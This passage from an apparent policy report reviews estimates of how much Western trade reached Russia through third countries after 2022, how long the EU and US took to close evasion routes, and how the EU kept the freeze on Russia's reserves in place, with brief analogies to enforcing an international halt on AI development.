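Tadashi Ito, writing for the Japanese research institute RIETI, found much less rerouting. Ito used annual trade data for 2019–2024 and estimated that the EU's embargoes cut its direct exports of the sanctioned goods to Russia by 73 per cent, and of high-priority items by 93 per cent. Ito's estimates also imply that Turkey's exports of the sanctioned goods to Russia rose by 88 per cent relative to its other trade and China's by 45 per cent. Turkey's exports of high-priority items quadrupled.

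EU sales of the sanctioned goods to Russia fell by $20.2 billion in 2022. China, India, Turkey and the countries around the Caspian Sea made up for about half of that fall, and for almost all of the EU's fall in 2023. These are year-on-year changes, so the 2023 figure seems to cover only the further fall in that year, not everything Russia had lost since the invasion.

To separate rerouting from substitution, Ito tested whether a country that imported more of a product from the EU also exported more of it to Russia. When a country's imports of a product from the EU rose by 1 per cent, its exports of that product to Russia rose by only about 0.02 to 0.04 per cent. The increase was larger for high-priority items that passed through Turkey or India, at 0.08 to 0.09 per cent.

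Ito's test improves on studies that look at each leg of the journey separately, but it probably understates rerouting. It detects rerouted goods only if the third country records them as imports, and about half of the extra Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan never appeared in those countries' import records. It also leaves out Hong Kong and the UAE. The finding that substitution mattered more than rerouting is more reliable, because the Russian customs data also support it.

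### The higher estimates

Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, concluded that indirect trade could have replaced everything Russia had lost. According to its figures, reprinted in JAMnews' *Chip up the sleeve*, the EU and the United States exported $133 billion more than before to Turkey, the UAE, the Balkans, the Caucasus and Central Asia in 2022 and 2023. Their exports to Russia fell by $114 billion over the same two years, which implies a leakage rate of 117 per cent.

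This calculation assumes that every extra dollar of goods went on to Russia, but the newspaper warned that the growth of these economies could explain part of the increase. Turkey, for example, received $55.5 billion of the extra exports. Its total exports to Russia in 2023, including its own fruit and clothing, were about $10.9 billion, only some $5 billion more than in 2021. Most of the extra goods must have stayed in Turkey, gone elsewhere or reached Russia without appearing in Turkish statistics.

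For the 50 product lines most important to weapons, the newspaper's estimate is more convincing. The newspaper compared imports with each country's earlier trend and found nearly $6 billion of extra purchases, while direct supplies to Russia and Belarus fell by $5.9 billion. This may overstate the leakage, because some of the goods went to countries that were rearming, such as Armenia. But the count also excluded China and Hong Kong, through which much of the trade passed. Turkey and the UAE made almost 80 per cent of the extra purchases. Kazakhstan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan together made about 12 per cent, which helps to explain why studies of those three countries find so little leakage.

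The Kyiv School of Economics and the Brussels think-tank Bruegel similarly found that Russia's imports of battlefield goods surged from mid-2022 and came close to their pre-war level, as Aris reported in *Russian technology imports at pre-war levels, tougher export controls needed* (2024). In the journal version of the Kyiv School and Bruegel research, Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2024) found that the goods came largely through mainland China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the UAE.

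Re: Russia's *Sanctions Review* (2024) reports that Russia imported $8.77 billion of battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023, including $2.06 billion of semiconductors. Chinese producers accounted for 41 per cent of the $8.77 billion, American producers for 25.5 per cent, Taiwanese producers for 7 per cent and EU producers for 6.1 per cent. Producers in the United States, Taiwan and the EU thus accounted for about $3.4 billion of goods that their governments were trying to keep from the Russian army.

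### Why the answers differ

The table sets out the main estimates by what they count.

| Source | What replaced the lost direct trade | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin and colleagues, *Lost in transit* | Western goods sent through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, 2022–23 | Under 10% |
| Chupilkin and colleagues, *Decision to leave* | Western brands of industrial and dual-use goods through third countries, 2023 | 20% |
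| The same | The above plus neutral brands | 46% |
| Ito | Sanctioned goods of any origin from China, India, Turkey and the Caspian countries, 2022 | About 50% |
| Novaya Gazeta Europe, in JAMnews | All extra EU and US exports to Russia's neighbours and trading partners, 2022–23 | 117% |

Small, valuable items with many sellers leak more easily than large machines that need the manufacturer's engineers, so an average over 2,000 product lines is a poor guide to any one of them. For an AI halt, the important product would be AI chips, which have already been smuggled despite export controls.

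Chinese substitutes explain much of the remaining gap. Whether to count them depends on whether the question is about Russia's access to Western technology or about its output. If a Russian factory replaces a German machine tool with a Chinese one, the ban has kept German technology out of the factory but may not have reduced the factory's output by much. Chupilkin, Peeva and their co-authors think that being forced to switch technologies could slow Russia's productivity growth over the long run.

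Nearly all the estimates measure the value of the goods, but an army's needs depend on the quantity. According to JAMnews, an international working group on sanctions calculated that Russia's supplies of critical dual-use goods had recovered to 90 per cent of their pre-war level in 2023. If that figure measures value and prices had risen by 25 per cent, Russia was getting only 72 per cent of the pre-war quantity (90 divided by 1.25).

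Estimates of the leakage also depend on when they were made. *Made in Eurasia* (Asanova and Kemerova, Novaya Gazeta Europe, December 2022) found that friendly countries were far from replacing the lost supplies of equipment and vehicles. The same newspaper reached its much higher estimate in 2024, with another year of data. The trend has since partly reversed. *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU's exports of military goods fell to 8 per cent of their pre-war level after the allies tightened enforcement in early 2024.

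Despite these differences, two independent sources roughly agree on the overall result in 2023. Summing the figures in *Decision to leave* puts Russia's imports of industrial and dual-use goods from all sources about 25 per cent below their 2021 value. ifo Institute's *EU Exports to Russia Down to 37 Percent of Prewar Level* (2024) reported that China's share of Russia's imports of sanctioned products rose from 35 to 61 per cent and Turkey's from under 3 to 13 per cent. EconPol Europe's notice of the same title reported that Russia still lacked about a third of these products compared with the pre-war period.

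Later estimates may be less reliable. Russia stopped publishing its trade statistics after the invasion, and its customs service has since begun hiding data on sanctioned imports, according to The Insider's *Covering their trail*. Researchers will have to rely more on exporters' records, which miss substitutes and smuggled goods.

### What it cost Russia in price and delay

Western-branded goods became about 20 per cent more expensive at the Russian border than the same products from neutral countries' brands. The gap widened until mid-2023 and then settled at around 25 per cent. Chupilkin and colleagues compare this to the tariffs the United States and China put on each other's goods in the late 2010s. Western brands made up about 35 per cent of Russia's imports by then, so roughly $7 of every $100 Russia spent on imports went on the mark-up. The mark-up was 34 per cent for brands whose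 owners had left Russia and 6 per cent for those whose owners were stalling.

Other measures of the price vary more. The average price of goods that Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan exported to Russia rose by around 70 per cent. Chinese exporters raised their prices for dual-use and industrial goods by 10 to 15 per cent more than for other goods, probably because they had fewer competitors. These averages also change when buyers switch to more expensive or cheaper models, so they are only a rough guide. Scheckenhofer and her colleagues estimated that the EU's military export bans raised trade costs by 19 per cent, far less than a fully enforced ban would have. A government at war can easily pay that much more for a component it needs.

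The delay was more serious but short. Russia's imports of goods with possible military uses fell by more than 60 per cent in March–May 2022 compared with the previous six months, according to the economics newsletter The Overshoot. Because the bans came with little warning, Russian companies had not been able to build up stocks. Traders needed about two to four months to set up new routes. In the customs data, third-country sellers' share of Western-branded imports began to rise in April 2022, the second month of the sanctions, and kept rising until mid-2023.

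Russian buyers also had to find new suppliers. Almost a quarter of the Western-branded goods they imported between March 2022 and December 2023 involved a combination of product, brand and selling country that was new since the sanctions. The American electronics brand once sold through Ireland supplied about 60 types of product before the war. That number fell to about 10 after the invasion, then recovered to more than 40 by the end of 2022.

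## How long the allies took to close evasion routes

By April 2022 traders in third countries were opening new routes to Russia, a process that took them two to four months. The allies took much longer to respond, needing more than a year to agree on a shared list of goods to watch. The United States threatened foreign banks after almost 21 months, and the EU first restricted its exports to a whole third country, Kyrgyzstan, after four years.

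### Lists of goods and contract clauses

In 2023 the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan drew up the common list of high-priority goods, which reached 50 product lines in February 2024. The list lets companies and officials concentrate on those 50 lines instead of more than 2,000. It is not binding, because the allies' export bans already covered these goods. Customs services worldwide use the same six-digit product codes, so Kazakh officers can look for the same items as German ones if Kazakhstan's government wants them to. The list's main effect on intermediaries is that they face more questions. For example, a manufacturer that gets a large order for navigation equipment from a new company in Bishkek now has a reason to ask who will use it.

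Since 20 March 2024, EU exporters of the most sensitive goods have also had to include a contract clause that forbids the buyer to re-export the goods to Russia. Sales to close partners, such as the United States and Japan, are exempt. The clause binds buyers whom EU law does not, and a buyer who breaks it can lose the supplier or have to pay a penalty. This should deter a distributor who wants to keep selling a European brand for years, but it will do little to deter a company set up for a single shipment. The clause also does not bind anyone who later buys the goods from the first buyer.

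In April 2026 the EU extended the idea to oil tanker sales. If the buyer breaks the clause and the seller acted in good faith, the buyer is liable, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *EU's 20th Russia Sanctions Package* (2026).

### Listing the intermediaries

The allies could also blacklist the trading companies themselves. The United States added several Chinese firms to its export blacklist in June 2022, about three months after the new routes began to appear. The EU first restricted exports to companies in China, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and other third countries a year later.

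The EU's lighter kind of sanctions listing tightens the limits on what EU companies may sell to the listed firm. The heavier kind freezes the firm's assets in the EU and forbids anyone there to provide it with money. Individuals also get a travel ban. In December 2024 the EU imposed the heavier kind on seven Chinese persons and entities (EU Reporter, *EU adopts 15th sanctions package against Russia for its continued illegal war*, 2024). Three had helped others evade the sanctions, and four had supplied Russia's military industry with drone or microelectronic components.

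Companies outside Russia have made up a growing share of additions to the lighter list. They were 12 of the 32 additions in December 2024 and 11 of the 26 in the 18th package of July 2025, according to European Outdoor Group's *EU adopts 18th sanctions package against Russia*. In July 2026 they were 27 of 51, including 14 in China and Hong Kong, according to 1848's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia*. The EU may have become more willing to confront third countries, or more of the trade may have moved to those countries.

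An EU listing binds only people and companies under EU jurisdiction. A listed trader can still buy from a Chinese wholesaler, or register a new company and order again from Europe. Registering a company takes days, but all 27 governments have to approve each addition to the list. The 18th package partly addressed this with a catch-all rule that lets national authorities demand a licence for a suspicious shipment even if the buyer is not listed.

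### Secondary sanctions on foreign banks

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which lets the US Treasury penalize foreign banks that carry out significant transactions involving Russia's military-industrial base. The Treasury can freeze a bank's American assets or cut off its correspondent accounts, which it holds with American banks to make dollar payments. The order does not require the Treasury to show that the bank knew what the payment was for. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of the military-industrial base to cover everyone it had blocked under its main Russia order, including Sberbank and VTB.

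A Turkish bank has no legal duty to obey these secondary sanctions, but it may not survive without dollars.

Banks and traders weigh this risk differently. Suppose a bank earns a fee of $5,000 on a $1 million payment for microchips, while its dollar business brings in $100 million a year. A one in 20,000 chance of losing that business for a year would cancel out the fee. The trader who resells the chips at a 20 per cent mark-up makes $200,000 before costs and may have nothing else to lose. The bank will therefore refuse the payment at a level of risk that the trader would accept.

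The EU has a weaker version, which bars people and companies in the EU from dealing with certain third-country banks. Those banks lose their European business but keep their access to dollars. In April 2026 the EU added four banks, in Kyrgyzstan, Laos and Azerbaijan. The two in Kyrgyzstan were Keremet Bank and Capital Bank of Central Asia, according to the Central Asian news agency Fergana's *EU Hits Kyrgyzstan With First-Ever Anti-Circumvention Sanctions in 20th Russia Package* (2026). The United States had sanctioned Keremet 15 months earlier, in January 2025, so even allies who agreed about a bank could act more than a year apart.

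### Kyrgyzstan and the tool of last resort

Kyrgyzstan's customs union with Russia lets traders import Western electronics into Kyrgyzstan as civilian goods and then legally export them to Russia under local trade codes, according to Eurasianet's *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions-busting* (2026). This trade surged in 2022.

In May 2023 the European Commission proposed a tool for restricting exports to third countries when goods sold there were meant for Russia, according to VATupdate's *Details of the EU’s proposed 11th package of Russia sanctions announced* (2023). The EU adopted this anti-circumvention tool in June. It was meant as a "last resort measure", according to Goedemans (2026), in *EU targets Kyrgyzstan as Brussels seeks to prevent Russian sanctions evasion*, an article for the Atlantic Council, an American think-tank.

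The EU had good reasons for caution. A listing affects a company that officials suspect, but the tool bans sales to every buyer in the country. A Kyrgyz workshop that needs a lathe for its own use can no longer buy one from its European supplier, who loses an honest customer. The ban could also push the Kyrgyz government closer to Moscow when the EU wants Kyrgyz customs officers to cooperate. Diplomacy and listings of individual firms did less harm of this kind, so the EU tried them first.

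In February 2026 David O'Sullivan, the EU's sanctions envoy, visited Bishkek. He said that European metalworking machines and radio equipment were entering Kyrgyzstan "with the sole purpose of being re-exported to Russia". Ursula von der Leyen proposed using the EU's anti-circumvention tool for the first time, though in the speech quoted in BTA's *European Commission President von der Leyen Sets Out New EU Sanctions Proposal* she spoke only of "jurisdictions" with a high risk of re-export. Vetoes delayed the whole sanctions package, which the Council adopted on 23 April.

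The EU justified the measure by saying that Kyrgyz imports of the controlled goods from the EU had risen by about 800 per cent from pre-war levels, and re-exports to Russia by about 1,200 per cent. According to Fergana, the import figure covers the first ten months of 2025, so the route was still heavily used more than three years after it opened.

The percentages do not show how large the trade was. They would be the same if Kyrgyzstan's imports of these goods had risen from €10 million before the war to €90 million and its re-exports from €4 million to €52 million, or if all four amounts were a tenth as large. But re-exports grew faster than imports, which suggests that a growing share of the goods went on to Russia, unless traders were also re-exporting more goods from outside the EU.

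The ban is narrow. EU companies may no longer export computer-controlled machine tools or radios to Kyrgyzstan, according to the Council's announcement in EEAS's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine*. Fergana adds that the banned equipment includes routers and modems. Greenberg Traurig says investigators had found such goods in Russian drone and missile production. EU companies can still sell Kyrgyzstan most other products but must check their Kyrgyz customers more carefully. The ban does not stop a Kyrgyz company from buying a Chinese machine tool and sending it to Russia.

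Kyrgyzstan seems to have worried mainly about its reputation. Daniyar Amangeldiev, the first deputy chair of its cabinet, said earlier in 2026 that the measure would have "consequences for our image". Central Asian governments have denied helping Russia evade sanctions, but after the EU acted, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, defended the re-exports, saying Kyrgyzstan was legitimately pursuing its national interests. That argument is reasonable from the Kyrgyz point of view, because Kyrgyzstan never joined the sanctions and profits from the trade.

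### Forty to 49 months

We can count the delay from April 2022, when third-country sales to Russia began to rise, or more generously from the end of that year, when the surge was obvious. The EU first used the tool 49 months after the earlier date and almost 40 months after the later one. Even counting from the later date, the EU took at least ten times as long to act against the route as traders had taken to open it.

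The EU took about 15 of the 49 months to create the tool, then left it unused for the other 34. The vetoes explain only the last two or three months of that delay. For more than two and a half years after June 2023, the Commission did not propose using it. An AI developer with a similar route to foreign chips could train several models in that time.

The table compares this with the other measures, counting from April 2022.

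| Measure | Date | Months since April 2022 | Who must obey | What an intermediary can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First US export restrictions on Chinese firms for supplying Russia | June 2022 | 3 | Sellers of goods under US export rules | American goods |
| Shared list of high-priority goods | By mid-2023 | About 15 | Nobody directly | Sales that suppliers would not have questioned before |
| First EU export restrictions on firms in China and the UAE | June 2023 | 15 | EU exporters | European goods |
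| US secondary sanctions on banks | December 2023 | 21 | Nobody directly, but foreign banks risk a penalty | Access to dollars |
| Ban on re-export in contracts | March 2024 | 24 | EU exporters, and their buyers by contract | The supplier, or a penalty |
| EU asset freezes on Chinese firms | December 2024 | 32 | Everyone under EU jurisdiction | European assets and business |
| First use of the anti-circumvention tool | April 2026 | 49 | EU exporters | The whole country's supply of the banned goods |

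One government took the quickest measure, using an existing power against a few companies. The slowest measure required 27 governments to agree to an action that would offend another state. The EU could therefore have acted much faster against individual Kyrgyz traders than against Kyrgyzstan, but the traders were also much easier to replace.

### What happened when banks refused payments

The executive order worked quickly. In early 2024 banks in China, Turkey and the UAE began to delay or refuse payments from Russia. Because banks see invoices rather than the goods themselves, they often refused payments for goods that nobody had banned.

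According to Chinese customs figures, China's exports to Russia rose strongly throughout 2023, but in March 2024 they were about 16 per cent lower than a year earlier. The fall did not last, and exports for 2024 as a whole came to about $115 billion, some 4 per cent more than in 2023. They then fell by about a tenth in 2025, partly because Russia bought fewer Chinese cars.

Turkey's exports fell further and did not recover that year, dropping 21 per cent from $10.9 billion in 2023 to about $8.6 billion in 2024. Turkish banks depend heavily on Western finance, while Chinese exporters could move to their country's many small regional banks, which do little dollar business. These totals include food and clothing, so they are a better measure of how much the banks disrupted trade in general than of what happened to military goods.

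The EU's later measures suggest where the payments went. In April 2026 it banned netting with Russian agents, in which an agent offsets what a Russian importer owes in China against what a Chinese importer owes in Russia, so that little money has to cross the border. The EU also listed a Kyrgyz company that runs an exchange for A7A5, a cryptocurrency backed by the Russian government, and banned all dealings with crypto platforms established in Russia. The Council said sanctions on Russia's financial sector were making it increasingly reliant on cryptocurrencies.

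The four banks it added that month fit the same pattern. A Russian importer would have little reason to use a bank in Laos unless bigger banks had refused. Such a bank may do so little business in dollars or euros that the threat of losing that business hardly matters.

### Banks or goods

The best argument for concentrating on banks is that they are fewer and harder to replace than traders. Every shipment needs a payment, whatever the goods or the border they cross, so pressure on a large bank affects thousands of traders, including those investigators don't know about. The Center for Global Civic and Political Strategies, the Washington watchdog group behind the study Eurasianet covers, recommends sanctions on banks, insurers and company-service providers because such sanctions could deter whole evasion networks. It also wants more monitoring of the places the goods pass through.

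Scheckenhofer and her colleagues found that the EU's military exports to Russia fell after early 2024, which partly supports this argument. But the contract clause and the last additions to the high-priority list came within three months of the executive order, so the fall can't be attributed entirely to the banks.

The counterargument is that traders switch to another route whenever the allies close one. According to Eurasianet, Kazakhstan's exports of high-priority goods to Russia rose by over 400 per cent in 2022 and have fallen sharply over the past two years. Yet the Kyrgyz trade was still many times its pre-war level in 2025, and flows of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan rose that year. Goedemans cites a Bloomberg report that Russia now relies on China for up to 90 per cent of its imports of sanctioned technology. If that is right, closing the Kyrgyz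 route completely would affect no more than about a tenth of the supply.

Kazakhstan's decline is still encouraging, because the EU achieved it without using its tool to restrict exports there. Western governments had sanctioned several Kazakh companies, and Kazakhstan could see that the EU might restrict exports to it next. Some of the trade may have moved to Kyrgyzstan, but moving it costs money because traders have to find new buyers and banks, and Russia pays their mark-ups.

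Pressure on banks seems to work better than pursuing goods, mainly because it is faster and affects all goods at once. In China, though, its effect on total trade wore off within a year. To sustain the effect, the allies would have had to act against small banks, netting agents and crypto exchanges as soon as payments moved to them. The EU took about two years to ban netting.

### The 22nd package

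The EU adopted its 21st package on 23 July 2026, as Kyiv Independent's *From crypto bans to shadow fleet seizures, EU gets creative* (2026) reported. The package restricted three companies in Kyrgyzstan, among others, three months after the EU had first used its tool there. When von der Leyen proposed the package in June, she also wanted a power to ban crypto services for an entire third country, which she called "a strong deterrent", according to Ukrinform's *Von der Leyen unveils new sanctions package against Russia*. This power is based on much the same idea as the tool the EU had left unused for 34 months.

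News reports disagree about whether the 22nd package followed in October. Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026) reported on 12 October that foreign ministers had approved it, adding about 1,600 names. The Council of the EU's press release on that day's decision, *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026), describes a "largest-ever package of listings" covering 826 Russian companies and 743 individuals, but does not number the package in its headline or summary.

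The real 22nd package came later and was still a proposal in late November. On 16 November Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said it would appear in the coming days, according to 24 Kanal's *Каллас анонсувала 22-й пакет санкцій проти Москви найближчими днями* (2026). Von der Leyen presented it on 23 November. Two days later EU leaders were still preparing to discuss it at a summit, according to Kommersant's *ЕС готовит саммит для обсуждения 22-го пакета санкций против России* (2026). UNN's *ЄС схвалив нові санкції проти росії та готує 22-й пакет* (2026) reported that ministers hoped to agree on it by Christmas.

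The October decision listed companies in Russia, whereas von der Leyen called third countries that help Russia evade sanctions "a major focus" of the November proposal, Anadolu reported. Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026) reports that the proposal would also tighten restrictions on crypto platforms and payment networks, and that the Commission has set up a task force to help enforce the crypto sanctions.

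The EU took one smaller step against evasion that autumn, when on 15 October it listed three people and nine entities for importing sanctioned goods into the country or helping Russia get round energy and financial sanctions, according to the Council of the EU's *Closing loopholes* (2026).

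## Keeping the coalition together after 2022

Within four days in October 2026, the United States licensed sales of Russian diesel and the EU added nearly 1,600 names to its Russia sanctions. The allies had not abandoned the sanctions of 2022, and Russia's reserves were still frozen. Keeping the sanctions in force, unlike adopting them quickly, depended on which governments had to renew each measure and who would pay if it went wrong.

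### Renewal every six months

Until December 2025, the EU's freeze on Russian reserves, like its other sanctions on Russia, ended after six months unless all 27 governments extended it, as Kreilinger explains in *Article 122 TFEU* (2025). The EU agreed to the freeze in a weekend, but then had to agree to extend it about seven times in less than four years.

This rule lets every government veto both new sanctions and the renewal of existing ones. Blocking a new package leaves the existing sanctions in place and gains Russia only a delay, but blocking a renewal ends them. If a government had blocked the renewal of the freeze, the Russian central bank could have withdrawn its money. A government can therefore ask for a great deal in return for allowing a renewal. No government carried out the threat against the freeze, probably because it would have had to face 26 angry partners, but the others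 could never be sure that none would.

### The vetoes of early 2026

Hungary and Slovakia used their vetoes to hold up the EU's 20th sanctions package from February 2026 until 23 April. The package included a ban on exporting machine tools to Kyrgyzstan. Hungary also blocked a €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine, which needed unanimous approval because it would enter the EU budget as debt.

Balliauw (2026) writes in *The Euroclear Saga*, a paper for the Brussels think-tank Egmont Institute, that the dispute over the loan was really about oil. Russian oil had stopped flowing to Hungary through the Druzhba pipeline, which crosses Ukraine. Ukraine blamed Russian air strikes, and Hungary accused Ukraine of sabotage. The quarrel suited Viktor Orbán, who was campaigning for re-election. He lost heavily to Péter Magyar on 12 April and dropped his opposition to the loan on 23 April, after Ukraine had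 made the pipeline usable again.

The Council adopted the 20th package on the same day, and Slovakia also gets oil through Druzhba, so the pipeline probably explains that delay too. If so, an unrelated pipeline repair and election delayed controls on machine tools in Central Asia for weeks.

The next round of sanctions was still difficult to negotiate after Orbán's defeat. In July, Euronews' *Chaotic sanctions negotiations expose cracks in EU front versus Russia* (2026) described the strains over the 21st package. Any of the 27 EU governments can hold up a package, as Hungary did.

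### Taking the freeze out of the cycle

By then the EU had protected the reserve freeze. On 12 December 2025 the Council adopted Regulation 2025/2600, which prohibits transferring the immobilised assets to the Russian central bank. It is based on Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an emergency provision that requires only a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

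The regulation has no six-month limit. The Commission has to review it every year, for the first time by 31 December 2026. Kreilinger lists three conditions for releasing the money:

- Russia must end its war of aggression.
- It must provide reparations that let Ukraine rebuild without economic harm to the EU.
- Its actions must no longer pose a serious risk to the EU's economy.

Even then, the Council can end the freeze only by a qualified majority and on a proposal from the Commission. Before December 2025, one government could have released the money by refusing to renew the freeze. Now it would have to persuade the Commission and at least 14 other governments.

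The EU had reason to hurry. An early 28-point American peace plan would have put some of the frozen assets into US-led projects in Ukraine, with half the profits going to the United States, and some into a joint American-Russian investment fund. Most of the assets were held in Brussels, so the plan needed European cooperation. But a single EU government that supported it could have ended the freeze by blocking the next renewal.

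### An economic power used for foreign policy

Article 122 lets the Council adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", in particular when supplies of certain products, such as energy, run short. Critics object that freezing another state's reserves is foreign policy, which requires unanimity under the treaties. Orbán called the regulation unlawful. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly added a statement to the minutes that the regulation should not become a precedent for bypassing the unanimity rule.

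The regulation supports the objection. Two of its three conditions for release, an end to the war and reparations for Ukraine, are foreign policy aims. The EU had also frozen the same money in 2022 as an ordinary foreign policy sanction. The main change by December 2025 was that the EU wanted to avoid the veto.

The EU argues in its defence that the war is also an economic emergency. The regulation's first article describes "exceptional and temporary emergency measures" against serious economic difficulties that Russia's actions have caused in the EU. If Russia got about €210 billion back, it could pay for more of the war that caused those difficulties. Article 122 mentions supply shortages only as an example, and the Council had already used it five times in 2022 and 2023 to deal with the war's effects on energy.

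When a measure has two purposes, the EU's courts usually look for the main one. By that test, the objection seems stronger, though judges may hesitate to release the money. They may first define the limits of Article 122 in another case. In August 2025 the European Parliament asked them to annul a defence loan scheme based on the same article, although Parliament supports the scheme itself.

Kreilinger also criticises Article 122 for leaving out the Parliament, but this matters less here because the Parliament has no vote on ordinary sanctions either. He warned that governments that opposed the workaround might retaliate with vetoes on other matters. Hungary's vetoes began about two months later, but the pipeline and the election are enough to explain them.

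### Belgium and the reparations loan

The EU also wanted to use the frozen money. Balliauw writes that American financial support for Ukraine disappeared in 2025 and that Ukraine could hold out only until the following spring. In September von der Leyen proposed a "reparations loan", and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called for a loan of €140 billion.

Under this plan, Ukraine would borrow the cash that had built up from Russia's matured bonds, mainly at Euroclear, and repay it only if Russia paid reparations. Russia would keep its legal claim on Euroclear, so supporters could argue that this was not confiscation.

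Belgium worried about what would happen if Russia demanded its money back. Euroclear owes the Russian central bank some €185 billion, more than a quarter of Belgium's annual GDP. If Euroclear had passed €140 billion of this on to Ukraine and the freeze had then ended, it would have owed money it no longer had. The EU therefore needed Regulation 2025/2600 before it could make the loan, because without it a single veto could have ended the freeze.

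Belgium also feared that Russia would bring an expropriation claim under an investment treaty that Belgium and Luxembourg had signed with the Soviet Union in 1989. The treaty allowed Russia to take such a claim to an independent arbitration panel, and nobody could predict the award.

The Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, told other EU leaders in Copenhagen on 1 October 2025 that he would agree only if every country signed an unlimited guarantee. He also wanted the countries that held the other frozen Russian assets, about €80 billion by his count, to contribute those as well. A capped guarantee might not have been enough, because Russia could claim damages on top of its deposits. If the other states had guaranteed €170 billion and a panel had awarded Russia €200 billion, Belgium or Euroclear would have had to pay the remaining €30 billion.

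During the talks on 7 November, a senior Commission official accused the Belgians of opposing the loan because they taxed the income from the frozen assets, and the Belgians walked out. Belgium had in fact promised all of that tax to Ukraine. Germany, Poland, the Baltic states and the Scandinavian members favoured the loan, but most governments stayed silent, which the Commission apparently took for consent. Denmark's prime minister threatened to outvote Belgium, but by then Belgium had quietly found enough support to block a vote.

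At the summit on 18 December the Commission suddenly accepted most of Belgium's demands. The draft now included "a full and uncapped guarantee", with "uncapped" in brackets because governments still disagreed about it. The Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, objected that her parliament would never approve such a guarantee, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, sided with her. Other leaders feared that Russia would retaliate against their companies, and the loan failed that night.

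Balliauw tells the story largely from the Belgian side, and he reports that the Belgian negotiators worded their demands as broadly as possible because they expected the others to back down. But the others did back down once they had to share the risk, which suggests that the risk was real. A country that hosted most of the data centres covered by a joint AI halt could end up in a similar position, facing lawsuits from the owners while its allies shared the benefit.

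António Costa, the president of the European Council, had an alternative ready. Within a few hours the leaders agreed that the EU would borrow €90 billion for Ukraine for 2026 and 2027. They exempted Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from contributing. Balliauw thinks the EU could have avoided the dispute by choosing joint borrowing from the start. But the Commission had resisted it because it feared a Hungarian veto. Orbán let the loan through in December and then blocked it, which delayed the money until 23 April, 126 days after the summit.

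### The Russian central bank's lawsuit

Russia's central bank sued Euroclear even though the EU had not lent the frozen money to anyone. A Moscow court awarded the bank $235 billion, or some €204 billion (at about $1.15 to the euro), which is a tenth more than the bank's frozen assets at Euroclear.

The judgment has not released the reserves, because EU law does not recognise it. Russia can try to collect from property that Euroclear or its clients have in Russia, and it could ask courts in third countries to enforce the judgment there. Belgium would find it harder to dismiss an award under the 1989 treaty, because it agreed to that kind of arbitration. Euroclear still has the cash to match what it owes, because the reparations loan did not go ahead.

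### American policy after January 2025

While the EU tried to make its sanctions last, American policy became erratic. The Trump administration closed KleptoCapture within weeks of taking office, but in October 2025 it sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. During the war with Iran in 2026, it waived sanctions on Russian oil at sea to help countries short of energy. It twice let the waiver expire and renewed it days later, then let it lapse on 17 June, according to NTD's *US Allows Waiver on Russian Seaborne Oil to Lapse* (2026).

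Congress meanwhile tried to make the sanctions harder to lift. Senator Lindsey Graham introduced a bill in April 2025 to punish Russia and the buyers of its oil. According to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), the bill would also lock in existing sanctions that the president could otherwise end "at the stroke of a pen". The administration backed it in a July 2026 *Statement of Administration Policy* (Office of Management and Budget, 2026), and Trump signed it in September.

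The bill contained a way out. The president could waive its measures by certifying to Congress that this was in the national interest and explaining why. Washington then took three decisions in eight days:

- On 9 October the Treasury authorised all transactions related to the sale, delivery and import of Russian diesel until 7 April 2027, in OFAC's *General License No. 135* (2026).
- On 15 October it extended a sanctions waiver for Lukoil into 2027, as Fitzgerald reported in *US extends sanctions waiver on Russia's Lukoil until 2027* (2026).
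- On 16 October Trump waived the main provisions of the Graham Act, two days before they were due to take effect.

The diesel licence followed a call between Trump and Putin. Trump said Russia would release up to 4.8 million tonnes, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Lifts Sanctions on Russian Diesel for Six Months After Trump-Putin Call*. That is about 36 million barrels, worth $3.6 billion at the coalition's price cap of $100 a barrel. This is small compared with Russia's oil income, but the licence means that coalition members now apply different rules. An American trader may sell Russian diesel at any price, while the EU and the United Kingdom still ban imports and enforce the cap on their own shippers and insurers.

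The Graham Act waiver stopped a 500 per cent tariff on Russian goods and 100 per cent tariffs on the top buyers of Russian oil, according to MLex's *US hits the brakes on Russia sanctions law, waiving tariffs, enforcement*. *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they take effect* (Singh and Ward, 2026) cites analysts who said the new measures could have raised oil prices further just before the midterm elections. The waiver also removed the Act's ban on lifting older sanctions. Congress had taken 17 months to pass the Act, and Trump waived most of it about a month after signing it.

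European governments criticised both the diesel licence and the waiver. On 12 October EU foreign ministers said that the diesel deal undermined transatlantic unity (Euronews, *EU decries 'concerning' Trump-Putin deal, insists sanctions on Russia will continue*, 2026). The EU must have begun preparing that day's nearly 1,600 new listings well before the licence appeared on 9 October, although Kommersant presented them as a snub to Trump. On 20 October Kaja Kallas called the Graham Act waiver "regrettable" (The Brussels Times, *EU condemns US waiver of Russia sanctions, warns of weakened global pressure*, 2026).

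The EU had also just taken two Russian oligarchs off its own sanctions list, and Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, urged it to examine its own policy before criticising Washington's, according to ForUA's *Міністри ЄС розкритикували рішення Трампа послабити санкції проти російського дизелю* (2026).

None of the October decisions ended the American sanctions of 2022. ABC News' *Trump signs order waiving Graham Act sanctions on Russia* (2026) explains that the waiver left all existing sanctions in place but gave the administration more freedom to remove them later. The diesel licence, which angered the Europeans most, also left the reserve freeze in place, because it forbids American banks to debit the Russian central bank's accounts.

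### What happens if nobody acts

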